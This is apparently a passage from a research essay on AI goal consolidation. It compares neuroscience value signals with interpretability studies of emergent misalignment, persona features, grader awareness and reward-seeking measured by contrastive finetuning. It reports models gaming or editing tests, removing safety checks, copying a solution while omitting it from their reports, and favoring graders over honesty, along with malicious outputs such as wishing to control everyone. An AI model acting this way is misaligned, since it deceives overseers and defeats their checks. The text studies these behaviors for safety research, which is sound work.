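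Two rewards can activate the same brain region without the region valuing them on the same scale. Levy and Glimcher tested for a shared scale in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011). Hungry and thirsty volunteers chose between safe and risky rewards of money, food and water. Some choices were between different kinds of reward, and the researchers used these to calculate each person's exchange rates. They then scanned the volunteers during choices that involved only one kind of reward. Partly separate networks tracked the values of food and money and converged in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the signals matched the exchange rates from people's choices.

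Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, used a method closer to probe transfer. People chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A classifier fitted to brain activity from the trials with pictures could decode value in the trials with sound, and vice versa. But a larger reward also attracts more attention, as *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* points out, so a decoder that transfers may be reading importance rather than value if it was fitted only to rewards. The same problem would apply to language models. Including punishments separates importance from value, because a severe punishment is important but has a low value.

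There is also causal evidence. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made more circular choices among foods than matched controls. Researchers at Washington University School of Medicine changed which juice monkeys chose by changing the activity of orbitofrontal neurons. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without altering either offer's value.

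### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but doubt that it usually makes choices this way. By value they mean a single number for each item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on what the alternatives are. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing a can of tuna to save a few cents does not seem to be comparing time and money on such a scale.

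Their main objection to the neural evidence is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with it. Candidates include attention, arousal and the vigor of a movement. Many experiments also offer only a few options. If neurons merely encode which of three juices is on offer, some will happen to fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and so appear to encode value. In fact, most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and among the rest, some fire more as value rises and others fire less. The objection about small sets is weaker against the preference vector, which Gilg and colleagues fitted to thousands of tasks and tested on new ones.

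The two sides interpret one early experiment differently. Neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the neurons encode relative preference, which is already the result of a comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute it to range adaptation, in which neurons adjust so that their limited range of firing rates covers the values currently on offer. They cite other recordings, in which cells encoded the value of apple juice the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Range adaptation would still make the signal hard to interpret, because a given firing rate would stand for a small reward in one setting and a large one in another. A network that rescaled its ratings by context would pose the same problem.

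Hayden and Niv propose a test whose results would be harder to explain in other ways. On a true scale of value, two offers of 0.05 milliliters of juice should together produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 milliliters, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. They knew of nobody who had tried this. Finding a signal that stays constant when an animal's preference changes but the reward's worth does not would also help. Researchers can change a preference this way by, for instance, drawing attention to one option. So far, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex has changed along with the preference.

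The brain may learn directly what to do, without rating the options. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns this way strengthens whatever turns out better than expected, and may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. It always earns the maximum, but the values can't be recovered from its tendencies, because the fourth action is as good as the third yet has the same score as the first. In one experiment, people learned which of two options brought more reward and, separately, which of two others brought less punishment. When later asked to choose between the poorer of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to pick the punishing one. They had apparently learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" rather than what each was worth.

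Other work questions whether the region is needed. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, note that animals can do without it in simple choices whose outcomes they have already experienced, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the result in its title. This result counts less against the theory because lesions in monkeys had already pointed to the central part of the region rather than the medial part. Evidence from rats is a stronger challenge, because separate groups of cells in their orbitofrontal cortex encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, although another region may combine the two.

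There is strong evidence that these regions carry signals related to value and that the signals affect some choices. It is much less certain that the signals form one scale for all goods, or that people use such a scale by default.

### Many goals on one scale

If the common currency theory is right, people have always had a shared value scale without their goals consolidating. The ratings on that scale also seem to change with need. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to the odor of a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it. Hunger and thirst are about the closest thing in biology to shards, and they may take turns driving behavior by raising and lowering ratings on a common scale. Finding such a scale in a network therefore isn't enough to show that the network's goals are about to merge.

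If Hayden and Niv are right, the absence of a scale is equally uninformative, because an agent can choose fairly consistently among unlike goods without one. This may apply to language models, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the example with the four juices. A network trained this way could come to pursue one objective everywhere and still have no direction that rates its options.

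Brains are only an analogy, and a shared scale might still precede consolidation in networks. In networks, researchers can run tests that are very difficult in animals, because they can record every activation and present as many new combinations as they like. They could offer a model two small rewards together and check whether the reading on the scale matches the reading for one larger reward. To learn about the model's goals, they would then need contexts that reliably reorder its ratings of the same options, as hunger and thirst do in animals. If the reordering shrank from one checkpoint to the next while the model still represented the context equally well, that would be much better evidence of consolidation than the existence of the scale.

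## Sparse-autoencoder features behind a spreading change of character

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers look for features without choosing in advance what to probe for, though they must then work out what each feature means. Researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Emergent misalignment is probably the clearest known case of one influence spreading across a model's contexts. Research on it also led to a prominent claim that an internal feature can give early warning of a change in behavior.

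### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two steps as

**z** = σ(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂.

The first step encodes one layer's activations **x** as a much longer list **z**, which holds the strength of each feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second step decodes **z** into a reconstruction **x̂**. Each feature has a direction, which is a column of *W*₂, and **x̂** is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. Training makes the error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² small while keeping few features active, by penalizing the number of active features or setting a limit on it.

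Suppose a layer has only two activations, and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE keeps only the strongest feature, and both **b** terms are zero. For the activations (1.2, 1.6), the three strengths are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. The SAE keeps the third, and decoding gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction. For the activations (1.5, 0.1), the first feature is strongest, and the reconstruction (1.5, 0) is off by 0.1.

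Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If the third feature responds mainly to sarcastic passages, they label it "sarcasm". *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels.

Real SAEs are far larger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. At most 64 of those features are active on any word or piece of a word. The researchers used the version of GPT-4o from before its developers turned it into an assistant, because they suspected that the features that matter for emergent misalignment form at that stage.

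### From insecure code to malice

In the original experiment, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and others fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. They published the full study in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model might answer that AI should enslave humanity.

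Wang and colleagues showed that the flawed training data need not be code. They generated good and bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Bad advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, and good advice did not. For example, a model fine-tuned only on wrong answers about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

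The team measured misalignment with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on insecure code led to such answers 17.7 percent of the time, and training on subtly wrong health advice led to them 61.5 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning could produce the same effect. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. A grader supplies only a score and no malicious text to imitate, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents. The retrained model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in its written reasoning.

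### How researchers found the toxic persona feature

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared the strength of every SAE feature before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on the 44 questions, and ranked the features by their average increase in strength. The top 1,000 became candidates.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength of each so that no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent, and selected the ten strongest features.
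3. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In the finished assistant, it also responds to prompts meant to get around the model's rules by giving it a transgressive character to play. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Most of the ten correspond to a kind of character, a genre or a tone of voice, and none clearly corresponds to a value such as fairness or loyalty.

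Steering along the toxic persona direction raised the original model's misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent. When offered a single wish, the steered model responded with a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models made them behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

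Wang and colleagues also steered the original model toward the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved for every set of bad answers and worsened for nearly every set of good ones. This helps explain why training on bad answers strengthens the feature, since a model can lower its training error by imitating a character who would give bad advice. The misbehavior may spread because that character is also inclined to do many other harmful things.

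In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad material strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters used to evade a model's rules. It weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made well-behaved models misaligned up to 62 percent of the time and nearly restored normal behavior in misaligned ones. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

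*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether such explanations generalize, because they rely on subjectively defined edits to a model's internals and on particular training sets. The replication in four models partly addresses this objection. The evidence that these features affect behavior is strong, but almost all of it comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

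### One character or several?

In the formula for two shards, emergent misalignment looks like a change in the weights. Before fine-tuning, the villain persona influenced the model's answers mainly when a story or prompt called for a villain. Afterward, it also had some influence in ordinary conversation. If its weight rose until it determined all of the model's behavior, the model's goals would have consolidated by the first of the two routes, in which the weights stop varying with context. The fine-tuned models were far from that point, and the one trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers to more than four fifths of the questions.

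No single feature accounts for the change. On a broader set of tests, steering with the toxic persona feature produced no factually incorrect answers, but models trained on bad advice gave them between 61 and 92 percent of the time. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire produced them 22 percent of the time. Models trained on different material also misbehaved in different ways. The model trained on insecure code was more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. None of the features reproduced any model's pattern of misbehavior on its own.

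OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature that fell most in misaligned models was one for the ordinary helpful assistant. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1 percent. The villain therefore seems to gain influence partly because the assistant loses it, as one would expect if the characters compete for control and have not merged.

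According to Wang and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues used another method, subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Removing the resulting direction made many different misaligned models behave better, so these models had something in common. But with the same method, they also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

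*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. This would be closer to consolidation than if training shifted the assistant toward harmful characters but left the model able to play many distinct ones. The paper proposes training a model on harmful material while rewarding it for preserving each persona's usual answers to a questionnaire. If the assistant still turned harmful, the shift would not depend on such a collapse. If the characters did collapse, the model might answer alike in every role, which could look like a single goal even if the model had only become worse at playing different characters.

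### A feature that rose before misaligned answers appeared

The result that bears most directly on early warning comes from training sets that mixed good and bad answers. Wang and colleagues kept each set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. They then measured the toxic persona feature and the misalignment score in each resulting model. These are the scores that Wang and colleagues report:

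| Share of bad examples | Misalignment, insecure code | Misalignment, subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 0.2% or less |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

The feature had already risen substantially in both series when 5 percent of the examples, or 300, were bad. The paper shows the size of the rise in a chart but gives no number. Clear misalignment appeared only at 25 percent bad examples for health advice, and even at 75 percent the code model scored only 0.7 percent for misalignment. The internal change therefore appeared at a smaller share of bad data than the behavioral change did.

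That is different from appearing earlier in training. Every row describes separate models that had finished training, so the experiment can't measure lead time. The model with 5 percent insecure code never became misaligned by this measure, and under Howe's rule of judging an alarm by whole training runs, an alarm in that model would count as false. The feature may respond to a small amount of insecure code without predicting misalignment. Researchers could check by training on the 5 percent mixture for much longer and seeing whether misaligned answers eventually appear.

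The behavioral test may also have been too coarse to detect an early change. A grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and only ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned, so the average rating could have risen while the misalignment score stayed at zero. The test could also have missed rare misbehavior, since even if none of 1,000 answers is misaligned, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent.

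A broader set of tests supports this concern. As the share of insecure code in the training data grew, writing insecure code was the first behavior to rise above its normal level, slightly before general misbehavior did. A developer who tested for that specific fault might therefore get a warning without looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues did not compare the false-alarm rates of the feature and the behavioral test, which would show whether the feature adds anything.

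The feature's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for instance by editing them. This model scored 0 percent on the 44 questions, but on other tests it was more likely than a comparison model to answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools and to remove safety checks that stood in its way. The internal change accompanied misbehavior that the main test had missed, so a rise in such a feature could still be a reason to examine a model more closely.

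A developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature could also miss some misalignment. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, some versions became both incoherent and mildly misaligned, but the feature was not very active in them. The researchers suspect that this is a separate phenomenon.

The team also had some hindsight in choosing the feature, since it found the feature by studying models it already knew were misaligned. To see how an auditor without this knowledge might do, the researchers ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning examples alone. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor could plausibly read through the top 100 features and become suspicious of these four. But two of the ten important features were not among the top 1,000, and the auditor would still have to work out which of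 the listed features affected behavior.

### Timing within a training run

In behavior, the narrow fault generally appears before the broad one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models repeatedly during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In runs that led to emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole task by step 8, the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

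This leaves a period when the model has learned the fault but has not yet become generally malicious, and an internal sign could be useful then. Behavior also provides a sign to compare it with, since a model that has almost mastered insecure code may be about to change more widely. But the 93 percent figure comes only from runs that became misaligned, so it doesn't show how often models master the fault without changing further.

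An especially simple form of fine-tuning makes the internal change easier to follow. The researcher freezes the model's original weights and adds a correction called an adapter. If *W* is a weight matrix and **h** is its input, a rank-one adapter changes the output to

*W***h** + *s* · **b**(**a** · **h**),

where *s* is a fixed scale. The vector **a** determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and **b** is the one direction it can add. Researchers can save **b** at each checkpoint and compute the cosine similarity between successive versions. A sudden drop means that the adapter has changed direction.

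Wang and colleagues report two results from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. An adapter on a single weight matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. The paper also found that the adapter's direction turned abruptly at about the point in training where the model's behavior changed, so the turn is a good marker of the transition but gives little advance warning.

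Later work casts doubt on even that. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeated the rank-one experiment, using the training set with the strongest effect and saving a checkpoint every five steps. It also tested a larger adapter on many of the model's weight matrices. Internal signals did not consistently predict when misalignment would begin. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a related criticism: earlier evidence based on the similarity of successive checkpoints is only correlational and lacks a baseline for how much an adapter would change direction anyway. This baseline matters because the vector **b** normally starts at zero, so its direction is likely to change quickly early in any run. An adapter trained on good advice would be a natural control.

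*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts its own set of persona directions before training any misaligned model. An ordinary, well-behaved model already has the internal representation, so in one sense it always precedes the behavior, and finding it is no warning. Only a rise in its activity could be a warning, and the evidence on when that happens is weak. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor usually raised its alarm only at the checkpoint where behavior changed.

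Wang and colleagues also followed the change in reverse. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers, using four examples per step:

| Steps of corrective training | Misalignment, secure code | Misalignment, good health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

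The toxic persona feature became less active as the misalignment score fell. In the model corrected with good health advice, however, it stayed above its original level after misaligned answers had almost disappeared. This remaining activity might make the model easier to corrupt again, or it might have no effect. Retraining both corrected models on a little insecure code would help show which is true.

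### Forecasts from the training data

Some methods try to predict a change of character before training starts. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed one in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which studied traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. To build a persona vector, they prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, average its activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other. They then compare the answers in a proposed training set with the answers the model would have given itself:

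forecast = average of **v** · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer),

where **v** is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the training answers lie much farther along the malice vector than the model's own answers, training on them should make the model more malicious. Chen and colleagues found that these forecasts correlated with how much each trait changed after training. They also found that models whose activations had shifted along a vector tended to show more of the trait, but this comparison used finished models, so the internal change only accompanied the behavioral one.

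The change in training error under toxic persona steering could serve a similar purpose. For a single example, it helps predict whether the answer is good or bad advice, with a score of 0.82 (1 is perfect). Averaging over a whole training set raises the score to 0.91. Developers could use either method to screen data before training.

These forecasts come before the behavior changes, but they don't track the model during training. A forecast depends on the starting model and the data, so it is the same whether the model changes at step 10 or step 1,000. The methods also work best when someone has written the training answers in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which change as it trains. Both methods also look for a trait researchers have already chosen, and consolidation has no known vector because the goal that takes over could be almost anything.

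### Hidden progress in grokking

The best precedent for an internal change that comes well before a behavioral one is grokking, or sudden late generalization. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network learning to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The network soon memorized its training examples but kept failing on new ones for thousands of steps. The researchers analyzed the finished network and found that it added numbers using sines and cosines. They then measured this mechanism at earlier checkpoints and saw it growing steadily while performance on new examples remained poor. But they knew what to measure only because they had already worked out the final solution, which nobody can yet do for consolidation.

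### Why counting value features would mislead

A fall in the number of a network's value features from one checkpoint to the next could indicate consolidation, but the count also depends heavily on the SAE. A small SAE might have one feature for honesty, while a larger one trained on the same activations might have separate features for admitting mistakes, quoting sources accurately and refusing to flatter. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite work showing that no size of SAE gives a final list of basic features. They also cite evidence of absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some of the cases its label should cover because a more specific feature activates on them instead.

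Four of OpenAI's ten features relate to sarcasm. Their directions are more alike than those of random features but far from identical, so they could be four tendencies or four parts of one. The SAE doesn't determine which, so an auditor's count of tendencies depends on whether the auditor groups these features.

Chance also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, changing only the random starting values. Across three runs, the SAEs shared fewer than 2 percent of their features. Penalizing large weights in the SAE raised this to about 35 percent, mostly, it seems, by eliminating weak or redundant features. In one comparison, the penalty reduced the number of working features from 16,384 to 1,699. The language model was the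 same in both cases, so a change in how the SAE is trained can by itself cut the feature count about tenfold.

Researchers could avoid this variation by using the same SAE for every checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues did before and after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning was brief, so the old features still fitted reasonably well. They warn that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a common set of features for two models. An SAE fitted to an early checkpoint has no feature for a goal that appears later. It would split that goal among its existing features or leave it in the reconstruction error, which is a serious weakness for detecting new goals.

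A feature's label can also be misleading, because the feature may respond to one thing and cause another. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Features rarely score highly as both. One feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat the word "school". Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model reads about honesty might have no effect on whether the model is honest.

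In the experiment on Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook had another language model judge whether steering with a feature moved the text toward the feature's label. Steering did so in 6.3 percent of samples without the weight penalty and in 13.0 percent with it.

Even a successful test can be misleading if researchers use only one steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in a small Qwen model labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it responded to disclaimers such as the statement that the model is only an AI. The model normally made these disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers about itself. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model made fewer of them and took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At the highest setting, the disclaimers disappeared, but many of the steered answers were also less coherent.

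The same study shows why suppressing features one at a time can undercount the ones that matter. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features that appeared to concern philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tire. When they suppressed all three, the recipe kept its grammar but lost its content, with placeholders in place of the ingredients. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. The three features apparently supported an ability that none of their labels mentioned. If several features support one goal in this way, a researcher who suppresses them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

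Better methods reduce some of these problems. Arad and colleagues made SAE steering two to three times as effective by discarding features with little effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in Gemma 2 to the tags that people had given to posts on question-and-answer forums. The features they selected usually caused what their labels described, and steering with them worked nearly as well as training an adapter. But the tags were for topics such as baseball, which are easier to recognize in a text than values. A model that has become honest for a different reason, for example, may write exactly the same words as before. Even with accurate labels, the number of features would still vary with the size of the SAE.

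Researchers would learn more from suppressing a feature at every checkpoint and recording the contexts in which the model's choices change than from counting features. For example, suppressing the toxic persona feature might at first change the model's choices only when it plays a villain, then also when it gives advice, and finally also when it writes code. That pattern would show one influence spreading. If the SAE split that influence into several features, the researchers would need to suppress them together.

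## Awareness of the grader during reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment appears when researchers deliberately train a model on bad material. In the ordinary training of the most capable models, the motive most likely to spread across many tasks is reward-seeking, which means doing what the model believes the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning in many environments, each pairing a kind of task with a grader that scores the result, such as a set of software tests or another language model. The tasks may have little in common, but all have a grader, so a model that learned to work out what graders reward could act on the same motive in every environment.

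In the formula for two shards, reward-seeking would be a new goal *u*₃ that takes over from the others. A model with this goal would write clear code and admit its mistakes only as long as it expected graders to reward it for doing so. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for awareness of the grader in a model's activations, while researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, have looked for reward-seeking in behavior. Neither group reports both measurements for the same model.

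### Reading grader awareness from activations

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the two models' capabilities and risks, describes a search for awareness of the grader using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. In one case, Mythos 5 was working on code whose saved history contained the finished solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model copied from the solution, explained its choice as ordinary engineering, and did not mention the solution in its final report. The tool described the activations behind that explanation as reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader.

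To estimate how common such awareness was, the researchers took coding transcripts from training and picked 50 random words or word fragments from the model's side of each. They translated the activations at those points into descriptions and had a language model check these for any mention of a grader. A second check used more context to determine whether the awareness was missing from the written text and to classify it as nominal or exploitative. Nominal awareness is limited to the grader's existence, while exploitative awareness extends to how the grader will interpret what the model does. Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the transcripts.

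Anthropic had divided its coding environments by the risk that a model would earn extra reward by exploiting a language-model grader. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there.

Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes makes things up, so the researchers checked its translations with a simpler method. They recorded the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions that added, for example, that the code was part of a training episode or that a language model would grade its style. The difference between the activations for the short phrase and those for each longer version gave a direction for that version. Activations from the high-risk environments were closer to these directions than activations from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, activations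 from transcripts that the first method had flagged were closer to them than activations from unflagged transcripts.

The two methods' agreement is encouraging, but they may be less reliable on single transcripts than on averages. The same card uses similar tools to measure whether Mythos 5 thinks it is being tested, and on that question the scores from different methods had only small positive correlations across transcripts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to measure grader awareness. The researchers suspect that, because grader awareness combines several simpler ideas, their SAEs either had no suitable features or had ones that their labeling method missed.

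### How awareness changed during training

The researchers repeated the measurement on checkpoints and found that both nominal and exploitative awareness rose in the high-risk environments, with nominal awareness rising more. They also used a monitor to search only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task. Such references might mean that the model was imagining what a grader would want. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes, but the number it flagged also rose.

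This analysis follows an internal sign through the training of a frontier model, so it is much closer to an early-warning study than a comparison of finished models is. It still doesn't establish a lead time, because the written references rose over the same training, and Anthropic did not set a threshold for either sign or report which crossed its threshold first. The analysis also used a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one in important ways, and Anthropic is not confident that the final model's training followed the same course.

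The rise could reflect better recognition of graded tasks rather than a change in motive. A model that has trained for longer has had more chances to learn what graded tasks look like, which by itself would raise nominal awareness. The smaller rise in exploitative awareness is harder to explain this way, although that measurement depends on a language model's judgment of short and sometimes unreliable descriptions.

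### Steering against grader awareness

To find out whether the awareness affected behavior, the researchers built three vectors from the same kinds of phrases and steered the model against them in a sample of the high-risk environments. They kept the steering weak enough to leave the quality of the output nearly intact. They then counted three habits that training seemed to have encouraged:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
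- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering made these habits less common. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior, and the vector that most specifically represented the exploitation lowered it most. The researchers did not measure other effects. However, the content of the model's solutions seemed to change little, and they saw no large increase in misaligned behavior.

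Grader awareness therefore has some causal effect on how the model presents its work, but there is no comparable evidence that it determines what the model does. The researchers steered only against awareness. They suggest also steering toward it and checking whether cheating increases, which would test whether awareness produces a general tendency to exploit graders.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. The researchers also made some training prompts resemble real use by making the requests more realistic and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the original prompts must also encourage these habits.

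Grader awareness fits the definition of a shard because it is active in some environments and mostly absent in others. If it were part of a consolidating goal, we might expect it to spread into the low-risk environments and into deployment as training continued, but it increased mainly in the high-risk environments. However, a single objective could produce the same pattern. A model whose only goal was reward would have little reason to think about the grader where doing so brought no advantage, or where it saw no sign of a grader. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to alter the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

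### Teaching opposite beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. In one simple example of reward-seeking, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

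Planting such hints in prompts doesn't reliably measure reward-seeking, because a model may suspect they are false. The team instead used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbook passages that treat a claim as fact. After training on enough of these documents, the model tends to believe the claim even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

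Teaching the model a single belief about graders would not be enough to show that it is trying to please them. Suppose the documents say that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like them too, or it may be using them simply because the documents mentioned them.

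The team's method, Contrastive SDF, sets the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature *f* while the developer prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* (grader wants *f*, developer wants the opposite) − rate of *f* (grader wants the opposite, developer wants *f*).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. If both copies used them in 80 percent, the gap would be zero, so the measure cancels out the model's general tendency to use comprehensions. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. The team also compared the grader with the user and with an invented European Union regulation, and compared these other authorities with each other.

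The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. On three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small and changed less. The trend therefore can't be explained just by later checkpoints absorbing documents better or obeying everyone more. But later checkpoints might absorb documents about graders more readily because they had been graded more during training, and that could account for part of the trend.

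The gap also grew for honesty, which matters more than coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. An early checkpoint behaved similarly under both beliefs, but a late one was much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

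That is some evidence for the strong form of consolidation, because in the late checkpoint honesty behaves partly like a means to reward. But the experiment covered only a few coding features and two honesty tests, and the dependence was partial, so some of the late checkpoint's honesty may have been unrelated to graders.

Contrastive SDF is best understood as a sensitive behavioral test. It measures a model's behavior after researchers have changed one of its beliefs, which puts its motives in conflict, much as the two-object mazes did for agents trained on one goal and then another. The method doesn't examine activations, so the growing gap is not an internal sign. It also tests retrained copies of each checkpoint, and the retraining could itself change how the model weighs graders against developers.

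### Checking the measure on known cases

Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on models whose leanings they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks. That version's grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favored the authority it had learned to flatter.

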